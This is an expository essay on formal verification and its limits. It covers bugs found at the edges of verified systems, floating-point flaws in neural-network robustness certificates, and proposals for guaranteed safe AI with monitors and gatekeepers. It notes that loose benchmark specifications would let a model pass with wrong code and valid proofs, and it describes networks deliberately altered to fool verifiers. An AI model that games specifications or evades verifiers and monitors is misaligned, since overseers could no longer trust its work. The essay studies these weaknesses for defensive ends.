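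The developers made this count themselves, and it would not include a case where the kernel followed its specification but surprised its users. They run hundreds of tests for every change to the code, and some of these are meant to catch such cases by checking that verified functions do what the developers intended, not just what they specified. Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, told Paulson that the team also tests verified code for speed and other timing properties.

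### Searches for bugs in verified code

Outsiders have also looked for bugs in verified programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version disagreed with the rest, that compiler was probably wrong, so nobody had to work out the correct output in advance. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed at least once and silently produced wrong code at least once.

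One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its optimisations preserve the meaning of a program. Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimisation stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could no longer make the development version of CompCert produce wrong code. They had designed Csmith to target optimisation stages, so this was a hard test of the verified part. However, Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamically allocated memory, so the search did not cover how CompCert handles them.

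Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reviewing and testing three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of the same data on several servers. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent when messages go missing or machines crash. Programmers find such protocols hard to implement, but the team found no protocol bugs in the three systems. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in practical use, they counted 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and do far more.

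Their explanation is that a proof adds redundancy. A mistake in the code normally makes the proof fail, so a bug goes undetected only if the specification or the verifier also contains a mistake that hides that particular bug.

In April 2026, the blogger kirancodes had the AI model Claude look for bugs in lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. Kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to try to make it crash, for about 19 hours. In 105.8 million runs,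 they found no memory errors in the verified code.

The 3/n bound doesn't apply to these runs, so they don't show that the failure probability is below 3 in 100 million. Fuzzers choose strange inputs on purpose and derive new ones from old ones, so the runs are neither typical of use nor independent. The theorems don't fully explain the results either. The one about recovering the original data covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, whereas an attacker would supply malformed ones. Claude attributed the lack of memory errors to Lean's type system, which rules out many of them before a program runs. Tools that detect memory errors also wouldn't detect a file that decompressed to the wrong contents.

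### Bugs at the edges of the proofs

All these searches found bugs in the code next to the verified parts. CompCert silently produced wrong code because of six bugs in its unverified front end, the part that reads the C source. One of them affected the comparison −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison should always be true, but CompCert made it false, as if it had converted both sides to unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into a very large number. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover such conversions.

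Nobody had proved anything about the code in lean-zip that unpacks ZIP archives. Claude's fuzzers gave it a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes of data. The program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by comparing the listed size with the actual size of the file.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in the three verified systems they studied. Eleven were in the "shim layer", which connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. These parts were typically only a few hundred lines long. Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about things outside the proof.

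| System | What the programmers took for granted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi | One read from the network returns a client's whole request | Only part of a request arrived, and the server crashed |
| Verdi | The server never crashes while replacing its saved data | A crash after it had erased the old copy, but before it had finished the new one, lost data |
| Chapar | The network delivers each message exactly once | A duplicated message replaced a newer value with an older one |
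| Verdi | The program never runs out of memory for nested function calls | One server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, and the leading server crashed while trying to update it |
| IronFleet | The build tool notices if the prover crashes | The prover crashed, and the tool reported that the program was correct |

The IronFleet bug is especially serious because it made the tools pass any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. McCarthy had suggested having a verifier check itself, since he thought a bug was unlikely to make it wrongly report that it was correct, but this bug would have done that. The fault lay outside the part that reasons about proofs. The prover crashed because somebody had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries, and the build tool missed the crash because it read only the first message in the output and the crash was reported in a later one.

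Verdi's memory failure complicates the claim that verified code has no bugs. Fonseca and colleagues classify it as a shim-layer bug, but the crash occurred in a function that the verification tools had generated from verified code. The function called itself once for every missing request, using more memory each time. The proof covered the function's return value but not its memory use.

Claude's fuzzers found a similar problem in Lean's runtime, which lean-zip runs on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra space for bookkeeping. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest whole number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and tries to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. When kirancodes wrote about the bug, it affected every version of Lean released so far, and a fix was pending. Lean's small kernel could not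 catch this bug, because it checks proofs and plays no part in running the finished program.

Two of CompCert's bugs resembled another item on McCarthy's list, the incorrect manual. Its developers' formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction field, so CompCert could put too large a number there. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the result.

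The evidence supports using proofs and shows where to concentrate testing afterwards. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests that duplicate and reorder messages, interrupt writes to disk and make the operating system return false errors, along with simple checks that the verifier rejects bad programs. These tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Extending the proof to more of the code also seems to help, since IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems and no shim-layer bugs. But the researchers studied only three research prototypes and did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier.

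Fetzer was right that the proofs could not guarantee what these systems would do when they ran, but he was too pessimistic about the proofs' value. He denied thinking that verification was useless, but he had accepted a summary of his position in which there was little to gain and much to lose from trying to guarantee reliability. In CompCert and the three distributed systems, the verified parts included some of the hardest code to get right, and long searches for mistakes in it found almost none.

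### Mistakes in the specification

Tests of the edges help less when the specification is wrong. IronFleet's developers had written code to discard duplicate requests, but their specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the modified server still passed verification. The developers said they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because the application running on the server could discard duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code explaining this. Before that, someone who built a payment system on IronFleet might reasonably have believed that the proof ruled out paying the same bill twice.

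The other specification bug was in a program for testing Chapar. If a user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, anyone who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. After confirming that the post was there, the program should have checked for the photo. It checked for the post again instead, so the second check could never fail.

One way to find such gaps is to break the code deliberately and check whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification probably omits something the code was doing. Fonseca and colleagues automated this by making random changes to IronFleet, such as deleting a statement or altering a condition. Their tool needed an average of 18 attempts for one function and 8,015 for another to find a version that no longer discarded duplicates but still passed verification.

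Specifications need more scrutiny now that AI models can write both programs and proofs. *AlgoVeri* and similar benchmarks measure how well models do this. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audits one such benchmark in Lean and lists 80 entries with faulty reference specifications. One is so loose that an empty output satisfies it. Another uses "or" instead of "and", which cancels the requirement to return the longest element. A model could satisfy either specification with a wrong program and a valid proof. A third wrongly requires a separator after the only item in a list, so a model could not prove that a correct program meets it.

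Having AI agents check each other's work helps with some of these problems. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote verified programs to check the output of automated solvers. They wrote two for each file format, so that a mistake in one would make their results disagree. Independent review still found errors in the specifications and in the trusted code that the agents' own tests had missed. Different proof kernels and solvers checked the two programs' proofs, which made it less likely that both proofs would be wrong in the same way. The project had no comparable protection against shared mistakes in the specifications or in the trusted code that reads the input files, which no human had read.

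## Proofs about neural networks and about AI systems in the world

To prove that a sorting program is correct, a programmer first has to define "sorted", which is easy. Nobody can define correct digit recognition as precisely for a neural network that reads handwriting, because there is no known formula that separates every possible 3 from every possible 8. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties, most commonly that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer.

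### Adversarial robustness

A classifier network takes an input x, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, computes a score for each possible label, and outputs the label with the highest score. For a chosen distance ε, the network is robust at x if every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε gets the same label as x. The distance can be the largest change to any single pixel, or the straight-line distance with the pixels as coordinates. Many networks are not robust, and an attacker can make them give wrong answers by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. A network can also be robust at x and still label it wrongly, for example by labeling an image of a 3, and every image within ε of it, as an 8.

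Testers can try many inputs near x, but not all of them. A verifier, a program that looks for proofs, can cover them all by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Researchers call this interval bound propagation.

Suppose a network decides whether a two-pixel image shows day or night. The pixels have brightnesses a and b, between 0 and 1. One neuron computes a + b and the other computes a − b, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The network takes the first neuron's output, subtracts the second's, subtracts another 0.2, and answers "day" if the result is positive. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the neurons give 1.0 and 0.2, so the result is 0.6 and the answer is "day". To prove that the answer stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 0.1, the verifier works out these ranges:

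| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| First neuron (a + b) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Second neuron (a − b) | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Result | 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 1.2 − 0.0 − 0.2 = 1.0 |

The lowest possible result is positive, so the network answers "day" for every image in the range.

These ranges are wider than they need to be. The first neuron gives 0.8 only when a is 0.5, while the second gives 0.4 only when a is 0.7, so the neurons can't give these values together. The true minimum is 0.4. If the pixels may change by up to 0.2, the same method gives a lowest result of −0.2 and fails to prove robustness, although the true minimum is 0.2 and the network is still robust. The verifier can fix this by splitting the range of a into four equal parts and repeating the calculation for each. The lowest result is then 0.1, which completes the proof. Many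 verifiers split ranges automatically, and some keep track of formulas in a and b so they lose less information.

A verifier is sound if every network it reports as robust is robust. A sound verifier may still fail to find a proof for a robust network.

### Exact arithmetic and the deployed network

The calculation above uses exact arithmetic, but computers normally run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. In the common 64-bit format, a computer can store every whole number up to 2⁵³, about 9 quadrillion, but only the even ones just beyond it. If it evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right, it rounds the first sum back to 2⁵³ and returns 0, although it returns 1 for the same terms in the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. In the 32-bit format the same thing happens at 2²⁴, about 17 million.

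Each neuron in a large network adds up hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a graphics processor divides the work among many small units. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together), and on some systems it varies between runs. The resulting differences in the sums are usually tiny, and they change the label only if two scores are nearly equal.

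Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, gave an early warning that floating-point error could make verifiers wrong. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small colour photographs, then checked them with a verifier called MIPVerify. For several ways of running the networks in PyTorch, a widely used library, they found pairs of images within ε of each other that PyTorch labelled differently, even though MIPVerify had certified that every image within ε of the first would get the same label. To find such pairs, they dimmed natural images until the verifier could only just prove robustness. The failures therefore came from the edge of what the verifier would certify, but the networks were ordinary and had not been tampered with.

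Some verifiers, including a few older than Jia and Rinard's paper, account for rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the range always contains the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call such a verifier theoretically sound, because its guarantees hold for the network in exact arithmetic. They call a verifier practically sound if its guarantees hold for the network as deployed. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, using sums like 1 + 1 + 2⁵³. A verifier that adds the ones first gets 2⁵³ + 2 without rounding, so its range contains only that number. A computer that starts from 2⁵³ loses each 1 to rounding and gets 2⁵³, which lies outside the range.

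### Testing verifiers on altered networks

Szász and colleagues altered a digit-recognising network so that its answers depended on the precision or order of the computer's arithmetic, to find out whether existing verifiers would notice. One altered network, using the same weights in both tests, labelled 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor and also using the same weights in both tests, scored 0.11 percent when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed ten at a time.

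The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the altered networks. They counted a verifier as detecting the problem only if it certified none of 100 test images.

| What the altered network was sensitive to | Environments where it gave wrong answers | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
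| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

All ten configurations missed two of the networks. Missing the precision-sensitive network is more worrying, because it did fail when it ran in the wrong format. The hardest of the order-sensitive networks never gave wrong answers because of its alteration in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should flag it anyway, since it is very hard to list every order of additions that a complex system might use. The harder, but not hardest, network is better evidence about the order of additions, because it did fail in one environment and six configurations still certified it. The other four detected it, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since the theory did not guarantee it.

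The researchers made these networks to mislead verifiers, so the study does not measure how often ordinary networks are affected. The finding is serious for anyone who relies on a robustness certificate for a network from a supplier they don't trust.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) offers some evidence about ordinary networks. It examines a certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how fast the result can change as the input changes. In the day-and-night network, L is 2, so a result of 0.6 cannot fall to zero unless the input moves a straight-line distance of at least 0.3. The certifier approves an input if the gap between the top two scores is more than L × ε. Other researchers had proved the certifier correct, and it does its own arithmetic in exact fractions, so any mistake had to come from rounding in the network.

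Murray took three ordinarily trained networks and searched for certified test images whose label would change within the usual ε. He found none, and could refute certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. After he altered the weights to magnify rounding effects, the same search refuted 24 certificates for the first network, 204 for the second and 370 for the third (7.9 percent of that network's certificates). The alterations lowered each network's accuracy by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have raised suspicion. The search covered only three networks and could have missed some cases, but the results suggest that rounding is a minor worry when the developer is honest.

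### Making the proof cover the deployed arithmetic

Murray fixes this by approving an input only if the gap between the scores exceeds L × ε plus an allowance for rounding. The allowance has to cover the worst rounding error at every input within ε of x. The new certifier rejected every certificate that he had refuted. On most of the networks he tried, it approved almost as many test images as before. The drop was larger on a network for colour photographs, but he recovered most of it by measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment.

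Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. The theory also assumes that the computer rounds each operation in the standard way, and it leaves out networks whose neurons use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, because computing those functions adds further rounding errors. Murray counts the verifier ERAN among the tools that are sound for floating-point networks, but Szász and colleagues dispute the manual's claim that ERAN covers systems where the order of operations varies at random.

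Developers can also avoid floating-point arithmetic by using fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of some small step, such as 1/256. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, provided the total fits in memory. The computer still rounds when it multiplies, but a verifier can put a firm limit on the error. Jia and Rinard recommended fixed-point networks in 2020, and Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic as promising.

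A third possibility is to fix every detail of the deployment, including the precision, the rounding rule and the order of every sum, and have the verifier follow the same steps. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds then contain the deployed result. In their example, a verifier that starts from 2⁵³ and adds the ones afterwards gets a range from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4, which includes the computer's answer. But a proof of this kind applies only to that deployment. If the operator changes the graphics card, the library or the batch size, somebody has to check that the order hasn't changed or run the verifier again. These details effectively become part of the trusted computing base, along with the compiler and the hardware.

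### Fog, night and low sun

A practically sound proof would still cover only small changes to pixels, and few things other than an attacker change images in that way. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, describes many robustness studies as using "narrow and artificial" threats. A self-driving car is more likely to meet rain, fog or an altered road scene. A larger ε doesn't solve the problem. Night changes nearly every pixel by a large amount, so an ε large enough to include a night-time image also includes vast numbers of images that no camera could produce. A network will get some of those wrong, so the proof will fail even if the network handles night-time images correctly.

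In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried to describe conditions such as fog, night and low sun in a form that a verifier can use. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. At many points along a road, they produced a clear image and an image with one of these conditions, both from the same camera position. They blended the two in proportions set by a number s, from 0 for clear to 1 for the full disturbance. The verifier calculated how far the steering could drift for any value of s. On one road this covered 133 positions. Ten strengths of fog at each position would give 10¹³³ combinations to test.

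One network made its largest steering error on a blend of the clear and fully disturbed images, so it would have passed a check of only those two images.

Ghalan and colleagues had first tried a standard physical formula for fog. Its images looked fairly similar to the simulator's fog, but they changed the network's steering much more, so a proof that used the formula would have been about the wrong disturbance. Blending has a similar weakness. An equal mix of a clear image and a foggy one doesn't necessarily look like a scene with half as much fog, and the fog in this study itself came from a simulator.

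The researchers also had to get from a limit on steering error to a claim that the car stays in its lane. At 20 miles per hour, with 0.67 metres to spare on either side, a constant steering error of 0.84 degrees takes the car out of its lane in about 1.85 seconds. Whether the error lasts that long depends on how quickly the network corrects itself as the view changes. Ghalan and colleagues estimated the correction time from drives on a simulated highway and used the same figure for a second road. The verifier calculates exactly what the network can output for a given set of images, but the claim that the car stays in its lane also depends on this estimate.

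### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to prove much more about AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed proving that a system's effects on the world will be acceptable. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system will meet the specification in the world the model describes.

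For an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, the world model would describe the generators, the power lines and the range of possible demand. The specification might be that the system must not raise the probability of a blackout by more than a small amount, compared with doing nothing.

The proof can be a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check. In a simple case without chance events, a certificate could assign a number to every state of the grid so that no action of the system ever raises the number, and every blackout state has a higher number than the starting state. The system could then never get from the starting state to a blackout. A powerful AI model could search for suitable numbers without anyone having to trust it, because a much simpler program could check the two conditions. This is one reason supporters of the approach expect it to become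 more useful as AI improves.

The main objection is that the certificate is about the world model, and someone has to check whether that model is right. If the model treats failures of different power lines as independent, and a storm brings down ten lines at once, the grid may fail even though the proof is valid. Smith made the same argument about the moon and the warning station at Thule. A world model for an AI system with many possible actions would also have to describe far more than a model for a radar station.

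In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure this risk for systems that navigate by camera. They record many runs in one environment and build a model in which each probability is a range, to allow for the limited data. From this model they calculate an upper limit on the chance that the system breaks its safety rule. They then record runs in a new environment and use Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability that it fits within the model's ranges. The result might be that, with 90 percent confidence, the system behaves safely on at least 99 percent of runs. If the new environment is very different, the confidence falls.

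In tests that included a simulated car estimating its position on a hill from images, the method could reliably tell familiar surroundings from changed ones. This guarantee is more realistic because it includes uncertainty about the model. But it requires recorded runs in the new environment and a prior belief about that environment, so the confidence comes from testing rather than proof. It also covers only the kinds of change that appear in the recordings.

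Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept that the world model can be wrong. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme based on these ideas, sets out their current thinking in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She expects that as AI models take over finding proofs, people will have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so she wants tools that help them find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. The programme's world models can express uncertainty, even when nobody can give a probability. While the system runs, a monitor would compare observations with the world model's predictions, and a backup controller could take over if they stopped matching.

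This is a reasonable answer for some systems. A monitor could notice that power lines were failing together more often than the model allowed, and a backup controller could reduce the load on the grid. A monitor is less useful if the first sign of trouble is the accident itself, if no sensor measures what the model left out, or if the system has no safe state to fall back on. Adding a monitor also makes part of the proof depend on how the monitor and the backup controller behave in practice, which somebody has to test.

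Writing the specification is a separate problem. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* noted that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. Engineers can define a blackout, but nobody has a formula for an honest answer or harmless medical advice. Ammann also lists an unsolved problem similar to the one Szász and colleagues found. Someone who receives a proof from another organisation needs good reason to believe that it is about the system they were given.

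### Research programmes in late 2026

Ammann's programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million in funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. He wanted to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

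The programme has changed considerably since then. In an interview that ARIA published as *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI models for the work because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that team to an open-source toolkit for writing models and specifications and checking proofs. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for AI in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who stayed on as technical adviser. In September 2026 ARIA was still inviting applications for cybersecurity work, according to its *Funded projects* page, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

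Ammann acknowledges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Dalrymple sounded more pessimistic in January 2026. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told *The Guardian* that the science needed to assume AI systems are reliable would probably not arrive in time. He thought the next best thing was to control and limit the damage. Other efforts to make AI safe by design have attracted more money but do not necessarily rely on proofs. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that Bengio's non-profit will use its 300 million Canadian dollars to develop an AI system that monitors other AI systems and sets limits on them.

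Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration of the ARIA toolkit was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA says it turned to cybersecurity because the need is urgent and results come faster. The change also makes the world model much easier to get right, because a firewall's environment is mostly messages in known formats and, as Barwise pointed out, computers are easier to model than most things. ARIA's main evidence that the approach can work also comes from software. In an earlier American programme, verified components including the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries a crew. Those proofs were about keeping attackers out of the helicopter's computers, so nobody had to model how it flies.

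## When simulation and calculation may replace a physical test

The designers of that helicopter did have to predict how it would fly and how much load its rotor blades could take. Engineers make such predictions with computational models, programs that solve equations describing a system's physical behaviour. A model can replace a test that is expensive or that they cannot carry out. Before relying on it, they need to know roughly how far its predictions are from reality and whether an error of that size would matter.

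### Two checks on a computational model

Suppose a machine throws a ball across a level field, and a program has to predict how far the ball goes. The program starts from the launch speed and angle, then calculates the effect of gravity and air resistance over a series of short time steps.

Verification checks whether the program correctly solves its equations, which are in effect its specification. Without air resistance, a textbook formula gives the exact distance, so an engineer can turn air resistance off in the program and compare the results. For a launch at 30 metres per second and 45 degrees, the program should give about 91.7 metres. With air resistance on, there is no such simple formula, but the engineer can shorten the time steps and see whether the answer settles. If steps of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 seconds give 83, 82 and 81.5 metres, each halving of the step halves the change,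 so the exact solution is probably close to 81 metres.

Validation means checking whether the equations are right for their purpose. For a program that predicts how far a thrown ball travels, that takes measurements of real throws. A spinning ball curves in flight, so a program that leaves out spin can solve its equations perfectly and still get the distance wrong. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, judged that engineers can carry out verification with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the main bottleneck. One reason is that the inputs are uncertain too. If nobody knows the launch speed exactly, the equations may not be the cause of a wrong prediction.

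### Estimating the model's error

A common way to separate these causes comes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (ASME V&V 20, 2009). The engineer begins with the error E, the simulation's result minus the measurement. If a model predicts that a metal casing around a heater will reach 102 °C, and a thermometer on the real casing reads 100 °C, E is 2 degrees.

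The model's own error, meaning the part that comes from wrong or missing physics, could be more or less than 2 degrees. The program solves its equations only approximately, which might account for 1 degree. Its inputs, such as the heater's power and the temperature of the room, are uncertain enough to shift the prediction by 2 degrees. The thermometer might also be off by 2. If these errors are independent, they will partly cancel on average, so the engineer adds their squares and takes the root:

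√(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3

The model's own error is therefore roughly 2 ± 3 degrees, or between −1 and 5 degrees. If the three figures are standard deviations and the errors follow a bell curve, the true value has about a one in three chance of falling outside this range. Doubling the uncertainty to 6 gives a range from −4 to 8 degrees, which should contain the true value about 95 percent of the time.

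An imprecise measurement makes it easier for a model to seem accurate. With a thermometer that could be off by 10 degrees, the combined uncertainty would be about 10.2 degrees, so a 2-degree difference between the model and the measurement wouldn't show that the model was wrong. But the model's error could be anywhere from about −8 to 12 degrees, so the apparent agreement would be very weak evidence that the model was accurate.

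In a teaching example from ASME (2026), a model predicts that a projectile will travel 86.61 metres, and the measured distance is 80.26 metres. The standard uncertainty is 6.52 metres for the prediction and 2.01 metres for the measurement. ASME calls the difference of 6.35 metres a bias and explains bias as a sign that the model's physics does not perfectly match the experiment's. That seems too strong here, because the two uncertainties combine to 6.8 metres, which is more than the difference. The physics might be fine and an input wrong. The predicted distance depends most on the drag coefficient, which describes how strongly the air slows the projectile, so measuring that coefficient more accurately would be the obvious way to find out.

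V&V 20 sets no limit on acceptable error. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that it assesses a model's error without regard to whether that error meets anyone's requirements. An error of between −1 and 5 degrees hardly matters if the casing has to stay below 150 °C, but it makes the model useless to someone who needs the temperature to within half a degree.

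### From tested conditions to untested ones

The comparison at 100 °C also provides little evidence of how accurate the model is for the same casing at 600 °C. A model's validation domain is the set of conditions in which engineers have compared it with measurements, and its application domain is the set of conditions in which they intend to use it. Where the two differ, engineers need a further argument that the model's error stays small.

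If the casing model leaves out the heat that hot surfaces radiate, the error at 100 °C could easily fall within an uncertainty of 3 degrees, because a polished casing radiates little heat at that temperature. At 600 °C the casing radiates about 30 times as much, and the model could be wrong by far more than 5 degrees. Other systems can change more abruptly. A thin metal panel under compression shortens in proportion to the load until it suddenly buckles, so a model that matches every measurement at small loads may be badly wrong at slightly larger ones.

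Slides by Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, distinguish "traveling" uncertainties, which belong to the model and carry over to each new case, from "non-traveling" ones, which belong only to the experiment. Missing physics and poorly known parameters are traveling uncertainties, while the thermometer's error is non-traveling. Sandia describes the traveling uncertainties as consistent between the validation conditions and the application, but this is an assumption about the physics, and for the casing it would be false. To justify such an assumption, an engineer has to know which effects become important at 600 °C, and they cannot learn this from a program that leaves out radiation.

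### Whether anyone can validate a model of nature

Earth scientists face an extreme version of this problem, because they often need predictions for places they can't inspect and times too far off to wait for. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that it is impossible to verify or validate a model of a natural system by the demanding standard of establishing that the model is true.

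Part of their argument is purely logical. If a model of an aquifer predicts that the water in a certain well will fall by two metres this year, and it does, it doesn't follow that the model is right, because a different model might have predicted the same fall. Philosophers call the mistake of concluding that it is right "affirming the consequent".

Their other reasons concern natural systems, which are never closed, so outside influences can always change the outcome. Researchers also have access to only a small part of what happens inside these systems. The results are also "non-unique", because different models can fit the same data. For example, the level in a well may depend on how much rain soaks into the ground and how easily water flows away through the rock. Doubling both leaves the level unchanged, so well measurements can't distinguish the two models. But in the doubled model the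 water moves twice as fast, so pollution would reach a neighbouring town in half the time.

Oreskes and colleagues held that agreement with observation confirms a model, but only ever partially, and that models are mainly valuable as aids to thinking. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) found that some modellers claimed validation was essential, others that it was impossible, and others that one could only ever show a model to be invalid.

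Engineers usually reply that a model doesn't have to be true, as long as its errors are small enough for a stated purpose under stated conditions. Measurements can support that claim, which answers most of the logical objection. The aquifer model with the wrong flow speed would still be adequate for someone who only wants to know how deep to dig a well. Oreskes didn't want people to give up on models either. *Models in the Geosciences*, a later review by Bokulich and Oreskes (2017), described modelling as central and indispensable to the field.

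The engineers' reply leaves out that calling a model adequate for a purpose means predicting that its errors will stay small in cases nobody has measured yet. Oreskes and colleagues were right that such a prediction is always open to question, but how open depends on how thoroughly people can examine and test the system. Aircraft engineers know what their wing is made of, can cover it with sensors, and can bend it until it breaks. No one can do that with an aquifer, or with most of the surroundings that a world model for an AI proof would have to describe.

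### The rule for aircraft structures

US regulations for large airliners allow a manufacturer to rely on structural analysis only for kinds of structure for which experience has shown the method to be reliable. For any other structure, the manufacturer must test enough to verify how the structure behaves under the required loads (section 25.307 of the federal aviation rules, in the current eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations).

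Those loads are based on the limit load, the highest load that engineers expect in service. The structure has to carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and it has to carry the ultimate load, normally 1.5 times the limit load, for at least three seconds without failing. Engineers also calculate the limit loads, and they have to validate their method by measuring loads in flight unless it is known to be reliable.

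The Federal Aviation Administration's *Proof of Structure* (2014) explains how much testing to expect. According to this guidance, the basic intent of the rule hasn't changed since the early 1940s.

| Structure | Typical case | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Materials or design concepts significantly different from anything tested before | Analysis, with new tests up to limit and ultimate load |
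| Similar new | Comparable to a tested design, but with changes such as different spacing of the ribs | Analysis that earlier tests have validated, with some further testing |
| Derivative | Nearly identical to a tested design, with some parts thicker to carry more weight | Analysis that earlier tests support |

For complex structures, engineers use finite element models, which divide the structure into many small pieces and compute how each one pushes and pulls on its neighbours. The FAA considers these models reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them, but it acknowledges that relying on tests alone is usually impractical. A wing has many critical combinations of load, and a test to ultimate load often leaves it permanently bent, so engineers must choose a few combinations to apply. Even for a new wing, then, calculation provides much of the evidence, and the tests mainly check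 the calculation.

### The A380 wing

Airbus tested the wings of the A380, the world's largest airliner, by bending a complete set upwards in Toulouse. The wings carried the limit load but broke on 14 February 2006, before reaching ultimate load (AviationPros, *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service*, 2006). FlightGlobal's *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture* puts the break at 1.45 times the limit load. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* quotes Airbus's head of engineering, who said only that it was between 1.45 and 1.5 times. At 1.45, the wings were 3.3 percent short of the required 1.5.

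AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that both wings cracked at the same moment, between the engines, when the wing tips had risen more than 24 feet (7.3 metres). The finite element model had estimated the point of failure to within 3 percent. That accuracy is impressive for such a large structure, but it wasn't enough, because earlier efforts to save weight may have left no margin for error.

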